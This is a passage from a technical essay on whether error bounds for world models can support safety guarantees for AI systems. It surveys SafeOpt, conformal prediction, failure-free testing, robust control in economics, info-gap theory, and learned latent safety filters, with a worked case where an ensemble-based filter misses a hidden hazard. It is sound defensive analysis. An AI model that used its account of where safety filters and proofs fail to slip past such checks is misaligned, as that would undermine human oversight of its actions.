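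Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens then in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a machine or treatment while avoiding settings whose results fall below a safety threshold. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a generated test function with a norm of 10, with an allowed failure probability of at most 1%. No run tried an unsafe setting when they used the correct norm. When they used a guess of 2.5, 1,338 runs did, more than 13 times the allowed rate. When they fixed β at 2, a rule of thumb from earlier implementations, 2,862 runs did.

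As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every existing implementation of SafeOpt relied on some such rule of thumb, so none had the guarantee described in SafeOpt's theory. A user can't simply guess high, because a very large B makes the algorithm treat nearly every new setting as possibly unsafe and stop exploring. Nobody has a practical way to judge which values of the norm are large for a given machine, either. A user would learn that a guess had failed from a measurement outside the band, but in this application the accident may happen during that measurement.

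Fiedler and colleagues therefore replaced the norm with two limits that engineers find easier to interpret, one on the noise in a measurement and one on how steeply the result can change between settings. Suppose a setting is safe if its result is at least 2, noise is at most 0.5, and the result changes by at most 2 for each unit of distance between settings. If one setting gives a reading of 5, its true result is at least 4.5, so every setting within 1.25 units of it is safe. If both limits are right, this method never tries an unsafe setting.

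The slope limit is still an assumption, although a mechanical engineer may know from physics how fast a quantity can change. Estimating it from trials does not solve this, because the trials already have to be safe. In the SafeOpt simulations, Fiedler and colleagues set the slope limit by computing the test function's steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%, which nobody can do with an unknown function.

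Later work has not solved this problem. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that algorithms like SafeOpt can't at present ensure safety in practice while they depend on an upper bound on the norm. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem of finding this bound "largely unsolved". *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) assumes the bound is known. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) suggests, as one practical option, computing the norm of the curve fitted to the data and multiplying it by a safety factor. The fitted norm can never exceed the true one, so the safety factor has to make up a shortfall of unknown size.

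Other methods for estimating the norm from data have some theory behind them. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) gives an estimate with a statistical guarantee. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) say in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that work of this kind treats the unknown function as random, which is often inappropriate when there is one fixed plant. Their method fits curves through denser and denser grids of exact measurements. The norms of these curves rise towards the true norm, and the method estimates it by extrapolating from how quickly they rise.

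The extrapolation was very accurate on test functions with a known norm, using up to 513 points for functions of one variable. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second of their two algorithms always gave an upper bound, but their results for a sine wave include an estimate of 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. The gap is harmless, but it shows that the output is an estimate, not a proven bound. They acknowledge that their theory is exact for ever denser grids, but that applying it to finitely many points is partly heuristic.

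The method assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and that the user can measure it safely and without noise. It also needs a dense grid, which limits it to a few variables. Wenzel and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated chemical reactor's controller, which they wanted to replace with a faster approximation. A computer can evaluate such a controller exactly, as often as necessary and without risk, but an engineer can't measure a physical plant that way.

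### Assuming that new cases resemble old ones

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into a region that contains the next true value with a chosen probability. It needs no limit on roughness. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) applies it to engineering designs, such as airfoils of different shapes, that each need their own controller.

Patel and colleagues train a predictor to estimate a design's dynamics from its specifications and hold back some designs for calibration. For each calibration design, they measure the distance between the predicted dynamics and the dynamics estimated from its recorded motion. One of these distances becomes the radius of the uncertainty set around the next prediction. With 99 calibration designs and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th smallest distance. They then look for the controller with the best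 worst-case performance among those that stabilize every system in the set. In their simulations, this controller performed better than standard robust designs.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new case was equally likely to appear at any position among the old ones. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. A change in the population breaks it, and deliberate selection can too. In the work that Patel and colleagues describe, engineers search for designs that perform well under the new controllers. A design found this way is not a random draw, and it may be unusual in ways that make the predictor wrong.

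Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over cases, so the region could be right for every ordinary design and wrong for the one in twenty that is exotic. Patel and colleagues also point out that their calibration data contain estimated rather than true dynamics, so the guarantee must also allow for estimation error.

An operator can monitor the assumption by counting misses. In 1,000 new cases, a 95% region should miss about 50, and 150 misses would be strong evidence that something has changed. Higher coverage requires much more calibration data. A finite region with 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 calibration cases, and one that misses only once in a billion cases requires almost a billion.

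### Counting trials without a failure

A developer can also skip the model and test the whole system. Suppose it fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) and falls to about 5% when np is 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, because any higher p would give less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A single failure in n trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

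The same arithmetic can test an error bound. If an engineer checks W under 300 randomly chosen operating conditions and never finds a larger error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of conditions where the error exceeds W is 1%, though this doesn't limit how far the error exceeds W in those conditions.

The rule becomes impractical for very rare failures. Aviation regulators commonly require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need 34 years, during which nobody could change the software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that testing can't establish such rates in a practical amount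 of time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian analysis. If an observer starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only about 50%. A much stronger conclusion requires strong evidence from before the test, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

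People also use AI agents so often that even a low disaster rate can mean many disasters. An agent that completes a million test tasks without a disaster has an upper limit of 3 disasters per million tasks. If users give it ten million tasks a day, the test has not ruled out 30 disasters a day. The limit is weaker if the tests are not independent. A million tasks generated from a thousand templates may provide little more evidence than a thousand tasks, which would raise the limit to 3 per thousand.

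The trials must also match the conditions of use. They don't match if users bring tasks the testers never thought of, or if the system behaves differently during testing. A failure in service would reveal the mismatch, possibly too late to prevent serious harm.

### Where someone could check the assumptions

Aircraft makers can check many of these assumptions before a new type enters service. They measure sensor noise during calibration, and they shake the airframe on the ground and in flight to measure how quickly vibrations die out. Grid operators have fewer opportunities, because they can record how the grid recovers from small disturbances but would not cause a major blackout to get data. The grid's behaviour also changes as power stations and loads connect and disconnect.

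No physical law makes the effects of a general-purpose AI agent's actions on people, organizations and computers fade at a known rate. A leaked password, for example, can do more damage in its second week than in its first. Developers can measure how often an agent fails on a fixed set of tasks and refute particular predictions about it, but neither bounds the agent's effects elsewhere.

| Method and its assumption | Aircraft | Power grid | General-purpose AI agent |
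|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case identification: noise stays within a limit and responses decay at a known rate | Largely checkable, through sensor calibration and vibration tests | Partly, for small disturbances and the present mix of equipment | No, because effects can persist or grow |
| Model invalidation: a set that fits past data also fits future behaviour | Partly, by testing at the edges of the permitted speeds and loads | Partly, using records of past faults, which include few extreme events | Only for situations that someone thought to test |
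| Gaussian-process bound: the function's norm is below a known limit | Rarely, though physics may justify a limit on slope | Rarely, though some components have known slope limits | No known way to check it |
| Conformal prediction: new cases are exchangeable with old ones | Partly, for aircraft of one type in similar service | Partly, until equipment, demand or weather patterns change | Only for a fixed stream of tasks, since users and tools keep changing |
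| Failure-free testing: trials are independent and match real use | Largely, but tests can't reach one failure in a billion hours | For mass-produced components, but not for the grid as a whole | Only for a fixed set of tasks, and only if the agent behaves the same way outside tests |

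## Choosing an error bound when none can be measured

Economists have long had to choose error bounds that they could not measure. A central bank sets interest rates with the help of a model of the economy, and it can't rerun the economy to measure the model's error. In the 1990s, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent began to adapt robust control to such decisions. *Policymaking under uncertainty*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, says the approach is attractive because policymakers needn't know how probable each scenario is. They still have to decide which scenarios are relevant.

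### A set of models that are hard to tell apart

Hansen and Sargent's method has four steps:

1. The planner adopts an approximating model, which plays the part of the nominal model and gives a probability for everything that could happen next.
2. Around it the planner places every alternative model whose relative entropy is below some limit.
3. The planner chooses the policy that does best under the worst model in the set.
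4. To fix the limit, the planner works out how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the worst model with the approximating one. This rate is the detection error probability.

Relative entropy measures how far an alternative model g departs from the approximating model f:

D = the average of ln(g/f), calculated with g's probabilities.

D is zero when the two models agree. If g is true, D is the average evidence against f in each new observation. The planner doesn't have to name a cause of error to calculate D, so the set includes mistakes nobody has thought of, as long as they are statistically small.

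The fourth step is meant to keep an absurd model from determining the decision, which is a common worry about worst-case planning. According to Hansen and Sargent's *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (2010), detection error probabilities can keep the amount of robustness empirically plausible.

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, applies the method to US consumption. In its simplest approximating model, consumption grows by 0.495% a quarter on average, with random shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The estimates come from 235 quarters of data. The worst alternative lowers the average shock by w standard deviations and changes nothing else. Its relative entropy is w²/2 per quarter, and with T quarters of data the detection error probability is

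p = Φ(−w√T/2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. When w is 0 the models are identical and p is 50%, the same as guessing.

Suppose the planner includes every alternative with a detection error probability of at least 10%. Then w can be as large as 2 × 1.28/√235, or 0.167, and the limit on relative entropy is 0.014 per quarter. Worst-case growth is 0.411% a quarter, or 1.65% a year instead of 1.98%. A pension planner who wants promises to stay affordable under every model in the set has to budget for the lower rate. At that rate, consumption after 60 years would be about 18% below the original forecast.

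The set shrinks as data accumulate, as a measure of ignorance should. With only 12 years of data, w would be 0.37 and worst-case growth would be 1.24% a year.

But the 10% only describes what past data can't rule out. Suppose average growth halves next year, a shift of half a standard deviation and three times the largest shift in the set. The planner leaves this possibility out because a statistician would almost certainly have noticed if growth had been that low all along (p is below 1 in 10,000). The data come from before the change, though, and contain no evidence about whether it will happen. They can mislead in the same way if people change their behaviour in response to the new policy, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

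The planner also has to choose the 10%. In *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, Okubo (2018) calculated that for this kind of model to fit US asset prices, investors would need enough doubt to give a detection error probability of 3.0% in the consumption model above and 2.8% in a second one. A threshold of 3% admits more alternative models than 10% does, and lowers worst-case growth to 1.49% a year. Researchers explaining investors' behaviour can check such a figure against market prices, but a planner who wants a safe policy has no comparable check.

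### Sims's objection

Christopher Sims, an economist at Princeton, made two objections to this work. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), he argued first that worst-case planning is not a rational ideal. The worst model can differ from one decision to the next, so a planner may act as if inflation will be high in one case and low in another, and can then accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money. Sims still regarded the method as a useful shortcut that can alert planners to beliefs they hadn't considered, provided they then ask whether those beliefs make sense.

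This objection has less force against a safety guarantee, because a verifier who requires a result for every model in a set isn't assuming that any particular one is true. Sims's second objection applies directly. He argued that economists were carefully analysing small errors, such as those in the coefficients of a linear model, while assuming away much larger ones. His example was a deflationary spiral. If interest rates fall close to zero, the central bank can't cut them much further and may lose control of prices. The robust-control papers he reviewed all used models that ignored this limit. The US Federal Reserve's policy rate reached it in December 2008 and stayed there for seven years.

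A planner in 2001 could have calculated every detection error probability correctly and still missed this, because the entropy set contains only models close to the planner's own. Sims wanted economists to treat worst-case calculations "as a tool for assessing uncertainty, not as a replacement for assessing uncertainty".

### A robust rule that failed under a different kind of error

Onatski and Williams (2003) showed in *Modeling Model Uncertainty* that a rule designed to withstand one kind of error can be fragile under another. In their small model of the US economy, inflation depends on the output gap (how far output is above or below its potential), and the output gap depends on the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation). The central bank sets its interest rate to a multiple of inflation plus a multiple of the output gap.

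Onatski and Williams first allowed errors of any form in the two equations, limited only in total size, and let that limit grow without bound. The best rule against such errors multiplies inflation by 3.10 and the output gap by 1.41. They call this rule "extremely robust".

Then they considered errors in the model's coefficients. They re-estimated the model with a few extra terms and drew confidence regions around the new estimates, with higher percentages meaning larger regions. The extremely robust rule made the economy unstable for some coefficients inside the 20% region. The Taylor rule, a well-known rule of thumb with multiples of 1.5 and 0.5, kept the economy stable throughout at least the 60% region. Statistically, the coefficients that made the economy unstable under the robust rule were almost as close to the new estimates as the original model's coefficients were.

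The rule failed because the first calculation assumed that the size of the error did not depend on the policy. If the central bank misjudges how strongly real interest rates affect output, the resulting error grows with the change in the rate. When inflation rises by one point and stays there, the robust rule raises the real rate by 2.1 points and the Taylor rule raises it by half a point. The same misjudgment therefore causes an error about four times as large under the robust rule.

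Onatski and Williams also used past data to estimate how wrong the model might be and looked for the best simple rule under several descriptions of that uncertainty.

| Description of the uncertainty | Multiple of inflation | Multiple of output gap |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the model is exact | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Probabilities, with almost no prior opinion | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Probabilities, with a prior belief that instability is unlikely | 2.75 | 1.25 |
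| Worst case, with almost no prior opinion | No rule they tried was stable | No rule they tried was stable |
| Worst case, with a prior belief that instability is unlikely | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The worst-case method gave a usable answer only with an added prior belief, chosen so that the Taylor rule would stabilize about 90% of the models drawn from it. That belief is defensible for an economy with decades of experience under similar policies, but a new AI system has no such record.

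The most damaging errors were slow ones, lasting longer than a business cycle. Onatski and Williams repeated the analysis without them, arguing that the model was not designed to describe the long run. This is reasonable for a central bank that wants to smooth business cycles, but a safety case that did the same would leave out the worst errors.

Other studies of monetary policy reached similar conclusions. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, found that most of their robust policies were more aggressive than the policy that is best when the model is exact, but that the details depended strongly on how they formulated the uncertainty. Tetlow and a co-author at the Federal Reserve concluded that robust control with the least structure was "too potent for the disease of misspecification". Robust control worked well when they aimed it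 narrowly at the part of the model that was wrong, but a planner would have to know beforehand which part that was.

Hansen and Sargent have since added structure to their method. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2022), the planner builds the set of models by first writing down a family of specific models, whose coefficients may be uncertain or change over time, and then adding all the unstructured models within a certain relative entropy of that family. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* separates ambiguity, which is doubt about which of the specific models is right, from misspecification, which is the possibility that all of them are wrong.

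The two-step set largely addresses the difficulty that Onatski and Williams found, because the planner can explicitly include the uncertain effect of interest rates in the family. It does less to address Sims's second objection, because somebody still has to think to include a model in which interest rates have a floor.

### Entropy bounds for an AI world model

To use this method, an AI developer would need a world model that gives probabilities for sequences of observations, because a statistician can't compare two models without them. A model that returns a set of distributions, as in the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, could serve as Hansen and Sargent's family of specific models. The developer would also need data from conditions like those the AI system will work in.

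The world model must give some probability to everything that can happen. If f gives an event zero probability and g does not, ln(g/f) is infinite for that event, and so is the relative entropy. The set then excludes g under any finite bound. A developer who wrongly treats some kind of accident as impossible can't correct the mistake by choosing a larger bound.

For very rare disasters, the method is limited by how little failure-free testing can show about the disaster rate. Suppose a world model puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion per task, an alternative model puts it at 1.6 in a million, and an agent has completed a million tasks without a disaster. If the alternative were true, a million tasks would still pass without a disaster about 20% of the time, and a statistician would then wrongly choose the original model. The opposite mistake is very unlikely, so the average of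 the two error rates is about 10%.

A planner with a 10% threshold therefore has to guard against a risk 1,600 times the modelled one. The resulting limit is 1.6 disasters per million tasks. The failure-free test gives a similar limit, 3 per million at 95% confidence, without any world model.

### Calculating how much error a decision tolerates

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for cases where nobody can say how wrong a model might be. The analyst decides what outcome is acceptable, then calculates how large the model's error could be before the outcome might be unacceptable. Researchers have used the theory to plan how to protect an endangered species and how to inspect shipping containers.

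As Ben-Haim (2008) explains in *Info-Gap Economics*, an analysis has three parts: a model of the system, a performance requirement, and a family of sets U(h) that spread outwards from the best estimate as h increases. The number h is the "horizon of uncertainty", and it usually has no upper limit. The robustness of a decision is the largest h for which every possibility in U(h) meets the requirement. In a simple linear case where the outcome must stay below a limit,

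robustness = (limit − estimated outcome) / sensitivity to error.

Suppose a grid operator must keep the risk of a blackout below 10 in 100,000 but is uncertain about demand for electricity. Let h = 1 mean that the demand forecast is wrong by up to 10%. Schedule A has an estimated risk of 2 in 100,000, which can rise by 4 for each unit of h. Schedule B has an estimated risk of 5, which can rise by only 1. The robustness of A is (10 − 2)/4 = 2, so it tolerates a forecast error of 20%. The robustness of B is (10 − 5)/1 = 5, so it tolerates 50%. B is the better choice by this measure, even though A has the lower estimated risk if the forecast is right.

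Whether A or B tolerates more error depends on the required limit. With a limit of 5.5, A tolerates an error of almost 9% and B only 5%. With a limit of 6, they tolerate the same error.

Control engineers will recognize the calculation. The positioning device's factor of 1.25 is a robustness in Ben-Haim's sense.

### Sniedovich's criticism and the replies

Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) that it can't deal with severe uncertainty. The method searches outwards from an estimate and stops at the first failure, so it tests robustness only near that estimate. Under severe uncertainty, the truth may be far from the estimate. In an online *guided tour* of the dispute, Sniedovich compares relying on this local test to mistaking a local optimum, the highest point nearby, for a global one.

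Suppose the grid example had a third schedule, C, that meets the limit at any demand up to three times the forecast, except when demand is 12% to 15% above the forecast. Its robustness is 12%, far below B's 50%. If the forecast is good, B is the right choice. If the forecast is little more than a guess, C may well be safer, because B could fail whenever demand is more than 50% above the forecast. An info-gap analysis would still rank B higher, because it measures robustness only up to the first failure and so ignores how C performs above 15%.

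Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis isn't local, because the sets keep expanding, usually without limit. He accepts that a different best guess would usually change the decision, but says an analyst needn't assume the guess is correct. This doesn't answer the objection, because however far the sets expand, a decision's robustness depends only on where the first failure occurs. Everything beyond that point could change without affecting the result.

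Sniedovich also argues that info-gap robustness is a case of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. Ben-Haim answers that the two can lead to different choices. An operator who believes the forecast is wrong by at most 5% would find a worst-case risk of 4 for schedule A and 5.5 for B. The operator would choose A under maximin but B under info-gap, because B tolerates more error. Ben-Haim concedes, though, that one can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice with a suitable error bound.

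Ben-Haim's best reply is a set of "proxy theorems", which show that under certain conditions, any change that increases robustness also increases the probability of success, even if nobody knows the probabilities. He notes that the result usually fails when an outcome must stay between two limits instead of on one side of a single limit. Where a theorem does apply, it only ranks decisions. The most robust option has the highest probability of success, but he acknowledges that this probability might be very small. A ranking can be enough for someone choosing between two conservation plans, but a regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system at all needs to know whether the best option is safe.

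Repeatedly widening an AI world model's error bounds and seeking a new proof from the verifier each time amounts to an info-gap analysis. The developer would need a central model to start from, which the guaranteed-safe framework doesn't require, and a common scale for errors in different parts of the model. If h = 1 means a 10% error in electricity demand, the developer has to decide what h = 1 means for the behaviour of a repair crew or a hacker. If the crew's behaviour dominates the risk and the developer makes its error range ten times too narrow, the reported robustness will be about ten times too high.

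Ben-Haim treats how much robustness is enough as a value judgement. The grid operator makes such a judgement when deciding what risk of a blackout is acceptable. But whether the demand forecast is wrong by more than 50% is a question of fact, and the operator has to answer it before relying on schedule B.

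## Testing whether the bound survives high dimension and long time horizons

An error bound that works for a small system may be impossible to check or too weak to use for a larger one. The data needed to check a model multiply as variables are added, and a small error rate per step can make failure likely over a long run. A reader can estimate both effects with simple arithmetic before looking at any proof.

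### Checking a model with many variables

An engineer who knows how steeply a model's error can change could certify a bound on that error by measuring it on a grid. If each of d variables runs from 0 to 1 and the error changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, each measurement limits the error at nearby states. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 10^d points, so three variables need 1,000 measurements and six need a million. Twenty need 10^20, which would take about three million years at a million measurements a second.

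The bound also loosens with more variables, because the center of a grid cell is farther from the nearest measurement. At the same grid spacing, the farthest point is 0.09 from a measurement with three variables and 0.22 with twenty.

The points have to cover the whole range, even if they are placed cleverly. If no measurement falls within 0.1 of some state, an error of up to 0.1 could go undetected there without exceeding the slope limit. Random sampling needs far fewer points, however many variables there are. But like failure-free testing, it limits only the share of states where the error exceeds the bound. It doesn't show where those states are, and a controller might spend most of its time in them.

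Knowing something about the error's structure can make the problem manageable again. If the error is a sum of ten parts, each depending on its own pair of variables, ten grids of 100 points cover all twenty variables with 1,000 measurements, although the ten parts' errors still add up. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) gives a similar result for planning software that learns from recorded runs which conditions each action requires. The number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. With ten actions and 100 yes-or-no variables, there are 2^100 possible states, but about 150,000 runs are enough to learn a model adequate for 99% of tasks, at 95% confidence. The result holds only if each action depends on particular values of particular variables and future tasks resemble the recorded ones.

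### Experiments that grow exponentially

A system with a long memory causes the same difficulty even if it has only one input and one output. If a plant's output is a weighted sum of its last N inputs, N coefficients describe it completely. The engineer chooses inputs between −1 and 1 and measures the output with noise that never exceeds a known limit. With a long enough experiment, the set of plants that fit the data shrinks to a width of twice the noise limit.

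Dahleh, Theodosopoulos and Tsitsiklis (1993), in *The sample complexity of worst-case identification of FIR linear systems*, showed that an experiment guaranteed to reach this width for a system with N coefficients needs at least 2^(N−1) + N − 1 inputs, and that 2^N + N − 1 are sufficient. They note that values of N around 20 or 30 are common in practice. For 30 coefficients, the minimum is about 537 million inputs, which would take about 20 months at ten a second.

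The experiment has to be this long because noise can hide a plant's response unless the inputs follow a particular pattern. Suppose a plant has three coefficients, each half the size of the noise limit, with signs plus, minus, plus. Their combined effect exceeds the noise limit only when the signs of the last three inputs all match those of the coefficients or are all opposite to them. Otherwise, noise could cancel the total. If neither pattern occurs, the measured output could therefore be zero throughout the experiment, both for this plant and for one with all three signs reversed. To distinguish every such pair of plants with N coefficients, the experiment has to include each pattern of N signs or its opposite, and there are 2^N patterns.

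Accepting a larger error helps for small N, but the growth remains exponential. If the engineer accepts a set twice as wide, the required length grows roughly as 2^(0.19N). The theorem's minimum is then about 25 inputs for 30 coefficients and more than 100 billion for 200.

These results cover the worst case, in which the noise takes whatever values make the plant hardest to identify. The effects of random noise tend to average out. If the inputs are random and the noise is independent between readings, the typical error in each coefficient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of readings. Keeping the total error in all N coefficients down to about the noise's standard deviation then takes roughly 0.64N² readings, or about 570 for 30 coefficients and 25,000 for 200.

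However, the bound now holds only with some probability, and only if the noise is random. Randomness is a reasonable assumption for electrical noise in a sensor, but less so for a mismatch caused by unmodelled dynamics, which depends on the inputs and can be in the same direction every time. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* shows that even with random noise, some classes of linear systems need exponentially many data points in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. These classes include systems in which the inputs reach some variables only through weak links.

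### Error rates over a long run

A verifier can allow for the chance that the world model is wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for doing so. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − e)^n.

The proof covers every run in which the model is right at every step. If the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, is at most e, the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ.

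| Chance of a model error per step | Guarantee for 100 steps | For 1,000 steps | For 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time therefore supports only a 37% guarantee over 1,000 steps. Many model errors do no harm, so the system may be much safer than that, but the proof doesn't show this. The guarantee is weaker if e limits the chance of an error at each step only on average over all possible histories. In the worst case, no run has more than one error, and the guarantee is 1 − ne, which is zero here.

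To keep the total failure probability below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps, e has to be about 1 in 10 million. By the 3/n rule for failure-free trials, showing this takes 30 million test steps without a model error, or almost a year at one step a second. For the same total risk, the test always has to last 30,000 times as long as the deployment.

A developer could get the same limit without a world model by completing 30,000 full runs without an accident. With the model, the developer can certify a new policy without starting the tests again, but only if e also holds in the states that the new policy reaches. For example, the model might always be wrong in a situation that makes up only one in 100 million test steps, which would barely affect the measured error rate. If the new policy enters that situation once in every 1,000 steps, e is 0.001 for that policy and the guarantee is back to 37%.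 A planner that searches for actions the model rates highly may steer toward such states.

Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar argument against relying on tests alone. They point out that conditions drift over long periods and that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. But their argument also applies to e if e comes from tests.

Planning by simulation adds another multiplication, because a planner that looks several steps ahead bases each estimate on many estimates for the next step, all of which have to be accurate. In the proof in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), each extra step of planning multiplies the bound on the failure probability by the number of available actions times the number of outcomes simulated for each. With 10 actions and 100 outcomes, the factor is 1,000. To keep the bound at 1% for a plan five steps deep, the planner has to keep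 the failure probability of the simplest estimates to about 1 in 100 trillion. The actual failure rate may be far lower, but the proof doesn't account for that.

### Safety filters on learned world models

Robotics researchers have recently tested safety methods on world models that a neural network learns from camera images. The network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A safety filter uses these predictions to check every action the robot proposes, and switches to a safer action if the predicted outcome is unsafe.

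Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tried to make such a filter cautious in situations the model's training data did not cover. They trained an ensemble of five to ten networks to predict the next latent state. The filter treated a proposed action as a failure when the networks' predictions differed by more than a threshold.

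Seo and colleagues first simulated a car that had to avoid an obstacle. The car's state consists of only two coordinates and a heading, so they could calculate on a grid which states were truly safe. They picked 181 difficult starting states from which the car could still avoid the obstacle. The car avoided it from 82% of these states with the new filter, and from 63% with a filter that relied on the model everywhere.

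Seo and colleagues' other tasks used a robot arm, and the latent state had 1,536 dimensions. No grid can cover that many, so they had to count accidents instead.

| Task | Accidents without a filter | With a filter that trusts the model | With the ensemble filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the middle block from a simulated stack of three | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| The same, with varied block size, weight and friction | 52% | 49% | 22% |
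| Replaying 50 recorded failures with a real Jenga tower | All had failed | 82% | 8% |

These are large improvements, but an accident in one in five attempts is still far too many for a safety guarantee. Seo and colleagues say that the filter doesn't formally guarantee safety. They set its threshold by conformal prediction, using 100 held-out runs in the simulated block task. This calibration limits false alarms, since in at least 95% of runs like the training data, at least 95% of the steps should fall below the threshold. It doesn't limit how many dangerous steps the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no examples of unfamiliar situations.

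### Why agreement among models is not an error bound

Disagreement within an ensemble measures only the part of each network's error that the other networks don't share. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same error, and then their predictions match but are wrong.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) produced this failure deliberately. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car used the filter designed by Seo and colleagues. Disagreement in the ensemble was no higher inside the area than outside, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

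An engineer can turn disagreement among an ensemble's networks into a formal uncertainty set by multiplying it by a safety factor, but must then justify the factor. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, set the error bound at a constant multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation and calculated a controller that is safe for every error within it. They call the ensemble's spread a "heuristic measure" of uncertainty, and their theorem applies only if the true errors lie inside the bound. In the slippery area, if the networks' predicted speeds had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.02 but the true speed was 1.5, the multiple would have to be at least 25. A larger multiple also shrinks the set of states that the method certifies as safe.

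Cao and Bansal use a more direct signal, the difference between the latent state their filter predicted and the one it infers from the new image after each step. When the two differ, the filter widens a set of possible states around the next prediction and judges the proposed action by the worst of them. With this filter, the car turned away in time. Their theorem limits the share of steps on which the error exceeds the set's radius. With the settings for their simulated robot arm, that share is at most 0.3 + 17/N over N steps, with 95% probability. For a run of 100 steps, the bound allows the error to exceed the radius on 47% of them. The experimental results were much better than this, but a proof that needs the set to contain the true latent state at every step can't use such a theorem.

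*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also limits a long-run error rate, and calls the result a soft guarantee rather than a hard one. A car can keep its long-run error rate within the limit and still crash during one of the errors.

### Dividing the model into modules

One way to handle high dimension is to check the model in parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining approximate models as modules, much as scientists describe a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Engineers can then use assume-guarantee proofs, which show that each module behaves acceptably as long as its neighbours do, and check that each module's guarantees satisfy the assumptions its neighbours' proofs make about it. With ten grid points per variable, ten modules of two variables each need 1,000 points in total instead of 10^20.

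Whether the promises are compatible depends on how strongly the modules affect each other. Suppose a power grid has ten regions, and the voltage error in each is at most 1% plus half the largest error among its neighbours. If every region starts within 2%, they all stay within 2%, because 1% plus half of 2% is 2%. If the regions pass on 90% of an error instead of half, the smallest promise that works is 10%, which may be too much for the equipment, and if they pass on all of it, no finite promise works.

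Splitting a model into modules also does little to make long time horizons easier. Any of ten modules can be wrong at each step, so each needs a tenth of the error rate that a single model would. Identical modules can share test data, which helps with mass-produced parts. But testing one region at a time won't show what happens when a heat wave pushes all ten outside their tested range together, or reveal a link between regions that the engineers left out.

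Modular proofs are therefore most convincing where designers have kept the connections between modules few and weak. A circuit breaker, for example, physically limits the connection between two parts of a grid. An AI agent with access to email, code and payments connects systems that their designers may have kept apart, so a developer would need to restrict the agent before a modular proof could apply.

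### Leaving out detail

Abstraction also reduces the dimension, by keeping only the variables that matter for safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how important it is to choose the right variables. They simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a block in a random position. The block was visible in the camera images, but the world model's 192-number latent state didn't retain it. They tested 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the proposed push safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. A filter using this latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair.

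Mootz and colleagues then trained a separate network, with a latent state of just 20 numbers, to keep only what helps predict danger. Its filter gave the right answer for both scenes in 86% of the pairs. They used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold, to limit the share of dangerous actions it would accept. The table shows how tightening that limit affected the safe actions. The second column applies (1 − e)^n to the 60 actions of a full run, generously assuming that the limit holds at every step.

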